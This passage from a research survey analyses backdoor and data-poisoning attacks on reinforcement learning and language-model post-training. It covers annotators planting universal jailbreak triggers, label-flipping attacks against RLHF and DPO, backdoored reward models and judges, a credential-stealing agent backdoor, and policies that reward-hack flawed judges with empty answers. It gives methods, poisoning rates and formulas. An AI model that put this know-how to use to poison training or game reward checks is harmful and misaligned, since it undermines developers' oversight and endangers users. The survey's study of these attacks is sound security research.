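These attacks differ widely in access, but the experiments behind them share several conditions, and the theorems depend on some of these too. These conditions matter for applying the results to language models.

**An attacker who doesn't change the agent's actions does better when the agent has few actions and tries all of them.** The attacker can reward the target action only after the agent chooses it. In Atari, an agent choosing at random among nine joystick moves would choose the target in about 2,200 of TrojDRL's 20,000 poisoned steps. With continuous actions, an agent may almost never choose the target by chance. Ma and colleagues identify this as a cause of failed attacks and conclude that the attacker then has to replace the recorded action with the target. Across 13 settings, many with continuous actions, TrojDRL's reward rule averaged a success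 rate of only 57.6%.

Daze instead gets around the problem by making the daze last longer the further an action is from the target, which hints at the direction to move in even if the agent has never hit the target. This requires a measure of distance between actions. If a language model's whole response counts as one action, the set of possible actions is enormous, and there is no obvious way to measure how far a response is from the target.

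**The policy starts untrained.** In the experiments with TrojDRL, SleeperNets, Q-Incept, SCAB and Daze, the victim learns the task and the backdoor together over millions of steps, so the attacker has no earlier behavior to overcome. The backdoor can even be too easy to learn. Ma and colleagues hold back their poison early in training because a simple rule linking a trigger to an action might otherwise interfere with learning the real task. InfrectroRL is the exception because it starts with a trained network, but it involves no learning. Language models, by contrast, enter reinforcement learning with behavior already learned in pre-training and SFT, and the KL penalty, where developers use one, keeps them close to that behavior.

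The proofs for SleeperNets, Q-Incept and Daze all assume that no ordinary situation contains the trigger. Otherwise the same observation would sometimes lead to the real consequences and sometimes to the attacker's, and the two would conflict. Daze needs its dazed observations to be distinct as well. The MuJoCo experiments guaranteed this by adding an extra number to the observation as a flag, which is about as distinct as a trigger can be. *SleeperNets* notes that attacks can still succeed if the trigger occurs naturally, provided that it is rare enough. SCAB relies on something like this, because its trigger is an opponent standing still for four moves, which an honest opponent could also do. In a language model's prompts, a rare string of characters would meet the condition, but an ordinary word or topic would not.

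## Can dishonest annotators implant a universal jailbreak trigger?

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr showed that dishonest annotators can plant a universal jailbreak trigger, a secret word that makes a safety-trained model give harmful answers on almost any topic. Annotators who compare answers for a language-model developer can't set rewards directly, which the attackers in TrojDRL and SleeperNets could, but their choices train the reward model that later sets the rewards. The attack needed about 5% of the preference data to be dishonest, although about 0.5% was enough to mislead the reward model.

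### The attack

People usually jailbreak a model by searching for wording that gets past its safety training, and wording that works for one request may fail for the next. Rando and Tramèr's attacker wants a single trigger that works with any request, like a password.

The attacker is one of the annotators. They write a harmful request and put the secret word at the end. The developer's model, which has not yet had safety training, returns two responses. Annotators are supposed to pick the less harmful one, but the attacker picks the more harmful one. The developer then trains the reward model on this pair and reuses the prompt in PPO.

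Let $p$ be a prompt, $t$ the trigger, and $r$ the reward model's score. The attack on the reward model succeeds if both of these hold:

$$r(p,\,y_{\text{safe}}) > r(p,\,y_{\text{harm}})$$

$$r(p+t,\,y_{\text{safe}}) < r(p+t,\,y_{\text{harm}})$$

The reward model must score the harmful response higher when the trigger is present, but still score the safe response higher when it is absent so that the developer doesn't notice a problem. The attacker then relies on PPO to train the same reversal into the policy.

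Hiring annotators would have been expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had published. In a random share of the comparisons, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, a family of open models. The table shows how often each reward model scored the safer response higher on test conversations.

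| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212 in total, the 7B reward model already scored the harmful response higher in more than half of the triggered pairs. If the trigger reversed every judgement of a model with 74% accuracy, its accuracy would fall to 26%, so the reversal is almost complete at 5% poisoning. Without the trigger, the 7B model's accuracy never fell below its unpoisoned level, and the 13B model's fell by at most 1.6 points, so a routine accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the attack. Six other trigger strings, including a single punctuation mark, worked about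 as well.

The policy was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models and tested the policies on 224 prompts, each with and without the trigger. They scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data, removing the trigger from the prompt first so that any difference in score came from the answer itself.

With one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared in both the 7B and 13B policies at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. A 3% rate was enough if PPO ran for two passes, though the attack was weaker than at 5% with one pass. A 3% rate also worked if only conversations about murder were poisoned, but that backdoor had limited effect on other harmful topics, so it was no longer really universal.

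Average harmlessness on prompts without the trigger did not fall as the poisoning rate rose. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, because a model can be harmless without being useful. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training runs sometimes produced badly formatted or useless text. At 10% poisoning, some sample answers to prompts without the trigger contain no words, which a developer would probably notice.

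### Why the policy is harder to corrupt than the reward model

The reward model only has to rank two answers that already exist. The policy has to write a harmful answer itself before PPO can reinforce it, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the SFT model. For the RLHF objective, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

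The probability that the policy gives a harmful answer therefore depends on that answer's initial probability and its lead in reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the SFT model gives the harmful one 1% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A one-point lead in reward raises the harmful answer's probability to only 7%, while a three-point lead raises it to 80%. Both cases count as the same mistake in the table's accuracy figures, so a reward model can misjudge most triggered pairs without changing the policy much. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's lead for harmful answers grew with the poisoning rate, even where accuracy had nearly stopped falling.

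A real PPO run also learns only from the answers it samples. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one pass includes about 212 triggered prompts. If the model writes one answer per prompt and 1% of those answers are harmful, PPO has about two harmful answers to reward. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it has about 21. A higher poisoning rate therefore helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident and by giving the policy more chances to sample answers that the reward model scores highly.

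Rando and Tramèr suggest another possible reason. Honest annotators often disagree about which answer is less harmful, so RLHF has to tolerate many conflicting labels, which may also protect it from a small number of malicious ones. Their experiments do not show how much each factor contributes.

Rando and Tramèr also fine-tuned 7B models directly on the preferred responses from the same poisoned data, without a reward model or PPO. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, they found no backdoor that carried over to new prompts and topics. SFT makes the particular responses in the dataset more likely, whereas in RLHF the reward model can apply the reversed preference to anything the policy writes after the trigger, including answers no annotator saw. Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF makes the backdoor universal. SFT is still vulnerable to narrower attacks, and they cite an earlier one that needed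 only about 100 poisoned examples to produce results such as negative text about one chosen subject.

### What depends on reusing the annotator's prompts

The trigger reaches the policy only because the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in PPO. If all the PPO prompts were new, nothing would activate the reward model's backdoor. If half were new, the share of prompts containing the trigger would halve, and an attack that poisons 5% of the data might become too small to work.

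Rando and Tramèr assumed that the poisoned dataset would be reused during PPO. They took this assumption from Anthropic's published description of its pipeline, so it was realistic at the time. The experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reuse the poisoned dataset during PPO.

The attack also assumes that nobody checks the labels. Searching the data for a strange word that keeps appearing at the end of prompts might expose it. Searching for harmful content would not help, because developers collect harmful prompts on purpose to teach the model to refuse them. Later attackers have tried to make the trigger harder to spot. *GREAT* (2025) replaces the fixed word with natural, emotional phrasing and aims for a backdoor that also responds to triggers not in the training data.

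The simulation may also understate the threat in one respect, because Rando and Tramèr had to use prompts and responses that other people had already produced. A real attacker could write prompts that get the developer's model to produce pairs of answers especially useful for the attack.

### Flipping labels without writing prompts

Many annotators only rank answers to prompts that someone else wrote. They have reward access but no observation access, so they cannot insert a secret word. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied what such an annotator could do. Its attack, RankPoison, makes a model give longer answers, which would cost users more on services that charge by the token.

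Flipping labels at random would damage the model's safety training and draw attention, so RankPoison chooses them in three steps:

1. It finds pairs in which the annotator's rejected answer was the longer one, since flipping these labels rewards length.
2. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, since flipping these does little harm to safety.
3. Among those, it flips the pairs with the largest difference in length.

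Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7B LLaMA model, flipping 5% of the labels. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 73.1% of test prompts, compared with 57.1% when they flipped suitable pairs at random. Average answer length rose from 63 tokens to 86. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random flipping raised it to 13.7%.

Flipping labels only on questions that began with "How" turned this attack into a backdoor. An attacker who uses an ordinary word as the trigger doesn't need to write any prompts, because the word is already in the data. The drawback is that the model's behaviour also changed on prompts without the trigger. Answers were longer for 70.2% of prompts with the trigger, but also for 54.4% of prompts without it. Harmful answers to untriggered prompts rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, so the backdoor wasn't well hidden.

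RankPoison also assumes that the attacker can read the whole dataset and flip any label in it. An annotator who sees only their own share of the comparisons would have far fewer pairs to choose from.

### Adding new preference pairs

A contributor to a public dataset can write the responses as well as the labels. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this access to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but the experiments help explain why the effect of poisoned data weakens between the reward model and the policy.

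They added 2,000 pairs to a dataset of about 44,000, and 3,500 to one of about 349,000. Most of the new pairs ranked a response with the desired opinion above an ordinary response. The others trained the reward model to penalize the opposite opinion. The poisoned reward models preferred responses with the desired opinion to good ordinary ones 80% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the opinion.

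Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-N training instead of PPO. The policy writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy learns to imitate it. They repeated this three times. In 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, subject and opinion, the planted opinion became more common and appeared in at least a tenth of the final model's top-ranked answers. Positive opinions were easier to plant than negative ones and often appeared in all or nearly all of these answers. On the smaller dataset, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers praised the chosen subject, for each of the six subjects.

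The attack's success depended on both stages. It always succeeded when the SFT model already produced the desired opinion in more than 5.3% of its samples, and almost always failed when the reward model preferred the attacker's response less than 82.8% of the time. These figures are specific to the experiment, but they fit the idea that a policy must sometimes produce the target behaviour by itself before training can amplify it.

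The attacker could meet the first condition because SFT trained the policy to imitate the preferred responses in the same poisoned data, which gave the attacker action access as well as reward access. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policy's answers, it seldom picked one with the planted opinion unless most of the answers contained it. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by taking SFT data and reward-model data from different sources.

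### Does DPO need fewer poisoned labels?

DPO has neither the reward model nor the sampling that weaken the attack in RLHF. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tried Rando and Tramèr's attack against DPO, using the same harmlessness data and three different 7B models. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data can be enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

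That comparison needs care because the two attackers chose their pairs differently. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned random pairs, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. The 0.5% result requires an attacker who first trains a clean DPO model, then finds the pairs on which it most strongly agrees with the original label:

$$m = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

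Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The attacker adds the trigger to the pairs with the highest $m$ and flips their labels. Of all the labels in the dataset, these most strongly contradict what clean training would teach.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of LLaMA-2 7B's triggered answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a carefully chosen 0.5% of pairs produced an average rating of 3.42, almost the same as a random 4% (3.43), while a random 0.5% produced 2.26. After two passes, the carefully chosen 0.5% reached only 2.09, hardly better than random. The result was also weaker on Mistral 7B. By a clean reward model's scores, the trigger's effect at 0.5% was about a quarter as large as at 4%.

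Choosing pairs this way requires detailed knowledge of the victim's model and data. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use a different model to find the best pairs. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential pairs (the top 0.5%), but LLaMA-2 shared almost none with either.

Carefully choosing which pairs to poison seems to help an attacker more against DPO than against RLHF. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the largest gap in harmfulness, the attack on RLHF worked about as well as it did with randomly chosen pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two training stages, first the reward model and then the policy, make it hard to predict which labels will matter most. DPO is therefore more exposed to an attacker with inside knowledge, but there is little evidence that it is more exposed to an ordinary dishonest annotator.

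Models trained with DPO can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO models trained on data with 10% poisoned pairs. The trigger was questions about AI, and the target was a negative opinion of AI. The models learned to prefer the poisoned responses, but this preference carried over only partly to their own answers to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO trains on the difference in likelihood between two responses, and it can widen that difference by making the rejected response less likely without making the chosen one likely.

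### The smallest number of flips

These experiments show that particular attacks work, but a better attack might need fewer labels. Several theoretical papers study the minimum number an attacker needs to produce a specific reward model or policy. That target could contain a backdoor, but none of the analyses depends on a trigger.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start with a simplified reward model that describes each response by a fixed list of numerical features and adds them up with learned weights $w$. For the $i$-th pair, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features, and let $\theta_i$ be the probability that the label favours the first response. Training settles where

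$$\sum_i \theta_i\, d_i = \sum_i \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\, d_i$$

The labels appear only on the left, as a weighted sum, so any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. An attacker who has found one set of labels that works can look for another with the same sum and fewer changes. Kusaka and colleagues show that this search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. They also derive upper and lower bounds on the number of changes needed.

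A large dataset can let the attacker achieve the same effect by changing fewer labels, because when there are far more pairs than features, many different sets of labels have the same sum. In tests on artificial data, this reduction appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. It is therefore risky to assume that collecting more data will dilute an attack.

The reduction in flips was smaller on real data. Kusaka and colleagues began with RankPoison at a 5% flip rate and trained three models with DPO. Their method removed 8% to 13% of the flips on one dataset and 20% to 30% on a larger one. The largest reduction lowered the flip rate from 5% to about 3.5% but also halved the attack's effect on answer length. The theory assumes the attacker knows the whole dataset and can adjust label probabilities smoothly, but a real label must be one choice or the other.

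Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, ask a similar question about DPO. They study log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response depends on fixed features $\psi$ and learned weights $\theta$ (here the policy's weights, not label probabilities):

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)\big)$$

Let $v = \psi(x,y_c) - \psi(x,y_r)$ be the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses. DPO's loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z = \beta(\theta \cdot v - b)$ and $b$ is a constant that comes from the reference model. The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights, depends on the label:

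$$\text{original label: } -\beta\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{flipped label: } \beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$$

Subtracting the original from the flipped version gives

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,v = \beta v$$

The current policy affects the gradient only through $\sigma(z)$, which cancels out of the change caused by flipping a label. If the policy already strongly favors the original label, with $\sigma(z) = 0.9$, the original label has a gradient weight of 0.1 in one direction and the flipped label has a weight of 0.9 in the other, for a total change of 1. If the policy favors neither label, both weights are 0.5 and the total is still 1.

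An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins. To reach a target policy, the attacker needs a set of flips whose effects add up to cancel $g^\dagger$, the gradient that clean training would have at that policy. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, and sometimes no set works. Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods and prove a lower limit on the number of flips:

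$$\text{flips} \geq \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

The limit follows from the size of the features. Each flip can move the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so a target gradient of length 100 with $\beta = 0.1$ would need at least 500 flips. For a given $g^\dagger$, a smaller $\beta$ raises this minimum. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ made their models easier to poison, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because $g^\dagger$ also changes with $\beta$.

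The cancellation is exact only when the features are fixed. A neural network's features change as it trains, so the effect of a flip generally depends on the current policy. Yang and colleagues show that a similar result holds for simple linear reward models, but it covers only the reward-modeling stage of RLHF and does not predict the effect of the PPO stage that follows. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same calculation for defense.

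*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many made-up preference pairs an attacker would have to add to force a chosen policy on the developer, under both RLHF and DPO. According to Yang and colleagues, these results imply that the number grows in proportion to the original dataset. This does not contradict the reduction in label flips that Kusaka and colleagues found, because an attacker who can only flip existing labels faces a different problem.

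### Poisoning through ordinary users' votes

Some developers also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ordinary users. A user can choose the prompt and the vote but cannot write the model's response. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The user gets the model to write the poisoned response by asking it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the answer whenever the false one comes up.

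The choice is random because the model must sometimes produce the false statement for there to be anything to upvote, but if it always did, training would have little left to change. Models followed the instruction well enough for the attack, and GPT-5 gave the unwanted answer in 43% of trials.

The main experiments used Zephyr, an open 7B model, and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from votes on single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One attack was meant to teach the model that an invented animal was real. In multiple-choice questions, the share of false answers rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker also included the target question in the prompts. Another attack planted false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time,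 up from 34% before the attack.

A poisoned model chooses a false statement from two options much more readily than it volunteers one. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the invented animal and the financial news, the model mostly gave the same answers as before poisoning. Even in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of open answers contained the planted claim. The exception was insecure code, where the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions after only 200 poisoned examples, perhaps because it could already write code that way. Under DPO, the reported effect on the invented animal was only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the effect under KTO, but it is far smaller.

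These attacks have no secret trigger, and the false belief appears whenever anyone raises the topic, but they are still relevant to how many labels a backdoor might need. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the absolute number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, while Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share matters more. The two groups measured different things, as Rando and Tramèr compared repeated passes over the same data and never added more clean data. The attacks also have different goals. Ordinary feedback rarely mentions an invented animal, so it does little to correct a false claim about one, whereas a universal jailbreak has to overcome thousands of honest labels that teach the model to refuse the same kinds of request.

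### How labels compare with direct control of the reward

A classic attacker with direct reward access sees the agent's action and then assigns a reward that trains the behavior they want. An annotator finishes work before PPO starts and can only say which of two answers is better, not by how much. Wang and colleagues call this lack of direct influence over the reinforcement-learning stage a main limitation of their attack.

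One difficulty from the classic setting largely disappears. In the two-action task from the previous section, a bonus had to exceed 49.5 points to outweigh the future rewards that the agent would give up. A single-turn language-model response ends the episode, so there are no future rewards to outweigh. The KL penalty creates a different threshold. In the best possible policy for the RLHF objective, the harmful answer is more likely than the safe one only if

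$$r(x,y_{\text{harm}}) - r(x,y_{\text{safe}}) > \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x)}$$

In the earlier example, with a 1% starting probability and $\beta = 0.5$, the harmful answer needs a lead of about 2.3 points. An attacker who sets rewards directly could choose a larger lead, but an annotator can increase it only by getting more dishonest labels into the data, and usually cannot see how large it is.

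The annotator does benefit from the reward model's ability to generalise. TrojDRL's attacker had to alter the reward at each of 20,000 poisoned steps. Rando and Tramèr's simulated annotator supplied about 2,100 labels at the 5% poisoning rate, and the reward model then applied the reversed preference to prompts and answers the annotator had never seen.

Dishonest annotators can use this route only when human preferences determine the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that GRPO with an automatic check uses no preference labels, so a dishonest annotator has no labels to flip. People who write the check or supply a finished reward model have much more direct control over the reward.

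## What can an attacker do who controls the reward model or the verifier?

An attacker who supplies a finished reward model, or the program that marks answers, avoids a dishonest annotator's main difficulty, which is that false labels compete with thousands of honest ones. The attacker can also test the backdoor before handing over the model or program. But the policy still writes its own outputs, and the attacker can only score them. Rando and Tramèr give this as one reason their backdoor transferred so poorly from the reward model to the policy.

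### Weights, checking code and judges

An attacker could tamper with three things, one of which is a reward model's weights. If developers download a reward model from a public hub instead of training their own, its publisher decides what it rewards. A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so a backdoored one can score normally unless the prompt contains a trigger.

An attacker could also control the checking code, which comes from the maintainers of grading libraries, or the answer key, which comes from dataset publishers. Simple checking code compares a final answer with the key and never reads the prompt, so it can't react to a trigger in the prompt. But each entry in the key belongs to one problem, so an attacker could falsify just the entries for problems that contain the trigger. The policy would learn these wrong answers only if it already gave them sometimes,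 and it would not learn to produce harmful text. A test suite gives the attacker more scope, because a test can require a program to do something specific.

The third is a language model used as a judge, which reads the question, the response and often a reference answer before giving a verdict. The company that provides the judge could tamper with it. Outsiders can also influence a judge that has not been tampered with, because it reads text that other people write. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that uses optimisation to find text that manipulates a judge's verdict.

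These suppliers don't normally control the training prompts, so they also need either observation access or a trigger that already occurs in the developer's prompts.

### BadGPT: a downloaded reward model

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of an attack in which the victim fine-tunes a language model with a reward model and training algorithm that the attacker provides. The policy was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using a dataset of 50,000 reviews. The trigger was a meaningless two-letter word.

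Shi and colleagues first trained the reward model on preference data, 10% of it poisoned, to give high scores to false answers when a trigger was present. They then ran reinforcement learning with the trigger in some prompts. The backdoor worked 97.23% of the time in the reward model and 98.37% of the time in the policy. Without the trigger, the policy's accuracy was 92.64%, compared with 93.76% for a policy trained without the attack.

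Almost all of the backdoor's effect carried over from the reward model to the policy, whereas much of it was lost in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. The task probably explains much of the difference. A film review has two possible labels, so an untrained policy will often produce the wrong one by chance, and the reward model can then reinforce it. A safety-trained model rarely writes a detailed harmful answer, so the reward model rarely has one to reinforce.

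### How much reward does a rare behaviour need?

The KL penalty determines how large a reward the attacker needs. As the previous section explained, the best possible policy under the RLHF objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model shows the target behaviour with probability $q$, the best policy shows it with probability $p$, and the attacker gives it $R$ more points than anything else. The rule then becomes

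$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{R}{\beta}$$

The reward multiplies the behaviour's odds by $e^{R/\beta}$.

If the reference model shows a behaviour once in a million responses and $\beta = 0.1$, raising its probability to 50% requires $R = 0.1 \times \log(999{,}999)$, or about 1.4 points. Raising it to 99% requires about 1.8 points. A behaviour ten times rarer needs only another 0.23 points. These are ordinary scores, since a reward model that scores one answer 1.4 points above another predicts that people would prefer it about 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, reaching 50% would require 6.9 points, which might look more suspicious.

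The formula describes the best possible policy, but training has to find that policy by sampling, so an attacker with reward access may achieve less than the formula suggests. If all 31,000 of InstructGPT's PPO prompts had contained the trigger and the model had written one response to each, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per response would have had about a 3% chance of appearing at least once. A 50% chance would take about 693,000 responses.

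Image generators provide some evidence of this limit. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on reward models that links an ordinary word in the prompt to a visual feature. For example, the attacker may want "fruit" to produce strawberries, or "old" to produce people with glasses. In the main version, the attacker submits pairs of images but cannot label them. The attacker takes a good image and changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, until the reward model's image encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers) represents it much like an image containing the target feature. Honest annotators prefer this image to a worse one, so the reward model learns to reward the feature. In a small blind test, annotators chose the altered image in 91.67% of 120 pairs.

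Poisoning 2% of the preference data was enough for most targets. With GRPO on the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, five of the six target features rose from less than 10% of triggered images to between 65% and 93%. The sixth target was cats drawn in a flat anime style, which the clean generator never produced in 256 attempts and the attacked one produced only 2% of the time. An older generator, SDXL, already drew anime cats 3.9% of the time, and the same attack raised this to 53%. Duan and colleagues suggest that the attack did poorly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because the generator almost never sampled an image that the poisoned reward model would have rewarded. DPO does not need the generator to sample the target first, but it still reached only 16% on anime cats.

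### Very large rewards lose their force under GRPO

Under GRPO, the attacker can't make up for rare sampling by offering a larger reward. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group show the target behaviour and receive a forged score, while the rest receive the same lower score. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the gap between the two scores, and each rewarded response gets an advantage of

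$$A = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

If only one response in a group of $G$ is rewarded, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, however large the forged score is. For the groups of eight that Guo and colleagues used, this is about 2.6 with the population standard deviation, or about 2.5 with the sample version. With the population version, no other set of scores can produce a larger advantage, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and their squares sum to $G$. The advantage shrinks as more responses show the rewarded behaviour. In a group of eight, it is 1 when four responses show it, 0.38 when seven do, and zero when all eight do.

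SleeperNets relied on rewards without a fixed limit, such as the −99 in the earlier two-action task, to cancel any reward the agent could gain later. GRPO prevents this, although the size of a forged score still has a small effect when honest scores in the group differ. In the earlier example, where two of eight answers were right and the attacker got a third marked as right, all three had an advantage of 1.29. If the forged score is 1,000 instead of 1, the forged answer gets 2.6 and the two correct answers get about −0.38, almost the same as the wrong ones. A huge score can therefore nearly erase the effect of the honest rewards in its group, but a developer could easily spot it.

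GRPO also helps the attacker by magnifying small differences in reward. If all eight answers would otherwise score zero, a forged 0.01 on one of them produces nearly the full advantage of 2.6. A check for rewards outside the normal range would miss the forged score. Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, which reduces the magnification of the smallest differences. The 1.4-point calculation doesn't apply to GRPO either, because rescaling the rewards changes their weight relative to the KL penalty.

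### A reward written by the attacker

Tampered checking code and false answer keys seem to have attracted little published work. Perhaps the closest experiment is Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *bi-GRPO*, where the attacker writes the whole reward function and also runs the training. For each harmful request, the model answers once with the trigger and once without it. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels both answers, and the program scores them as a pair:

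| Without the trigger | With the trigger | Score without the trigger | Score with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 3 | 3 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful | Safe | −3 | −3 |

The reward also includes terms for good formatting, for long answers when the trigger is present, and for short answers when it is absent. Ji and colleagues removed the KL penalty to let the model move further from its original behaviour.

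They trained three safety-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests. On five sets of test prompts, the trigger produced harmful answers 98.9% to 100% of the time. Stealth varied more. On one test set, the share of harmful answers without the trigger rose from 1.1% to 12.1% for Llama-2 7B but fell from 29.0% to 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard supplied both the training reward and these measurements, so the success rates may be somewhat too high.

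The result shows that an attacker can plant a universal jailbreak with modest rewards. However, this attacker also adds the trigger to the prompts, chooses how to group the responses and turns off the KL penalty. Someone who contributed only a grading function to another company's training run could not do any of these things.

Reward access may add little when the attacker already has stronger access. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used SFT to give agents a backdoor that secretly sends the user's credentials to the attacker once the system date reaches a chosen year. They then ran GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, using a reward designed to strengthen the backdoor. The success rate rose by at most 0.2 percentage points, but SFT had already brought it to at least 99.6%, so there was little room for improvement. The clearest change was in stealth. With more random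 sampling, the smaller model activated the backdoor in 1.28% of untriggered cases after SFT, compared with 0.66% after GRPO without the penalty. Results varied by about half a percentage point between training runs, so even this difference is uncertain.

### Judges with planted flaws and accidental ones

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the judge. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, trained judges that mark responses from 1 to 5, and a second model that always put a trigger word in its responses. They compared three levels of access to the judge's training data, with 10% of the data poisoned:

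- **Inputs only.** The attacker plants the trigger in good responses, as someone might by posting them on a website, and leaves the marks alone. With a rare word as the trigger, the average mark rose from 1.3 to 2.3. With a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger, it fell slightly.
- **Inputs and marks.** A malicious annotator also changes the marks but can't choose which examples to poison. The rare word raised the average from 1.4 to 3.0, and the writing style raised it from 2.4 to 4.6.
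- **Full control.** The attacker also chooses which examples to poison, as the publisher of the judge's weights could. The rare word raised the average from 1.5 to 4.9.

With full control, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to make the judge give top marks 81.2% of the time. Tong and colleagues measured only the marks and did not train a policy with the judges. If a developer did so, a trigger in the response would probably teach the policy to write the trigger word everywhere, which is not a backdoor. To create one, the attacker would need the judge to react to something in the user's instruction. Under full control, a trigger there produced top marks 60% of the time, compared with 93.8% for one in the response.

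Judges can have serious flaws even when no attacker has tampered with them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such a flaw when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock phrases that usually open a worked solution. Its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these phrases as correct even though it had the correct answers. Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten similarly empty responses, including single punctuation marks. Two large open models accepted one stock phrase as correct 60% to 90% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted a lone colon up to 35% of the time. Retraining smaller judges with 20,000 truncated answers labelled as wrong brought the error rate close to zero.

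A policy can find such a flaw by itself. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a small policy with GRPO on 500 mathematics problems, using a 30-billion-parameter judge. In five of ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. Across these runs and others on easier problems, 88% of the wrong answers it accepted were empty. With a judge retrained to resist such tricks, none of the ten runs collapsed. With a larger policy, the original judge accepted fewer wrong answers, between 96 and 191 in each of three runs, probably because the policy could solve more of the problems.

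These flaws aren't backdoors, because they affect every prompt and soon ruin the model. But they show that a policy can learn to exploit a faulty reward without seeing examples of the rewarded output, if it can produce that output by chance, as it easily can with an empty answer.

### The goblins: a faulty reward in a released model

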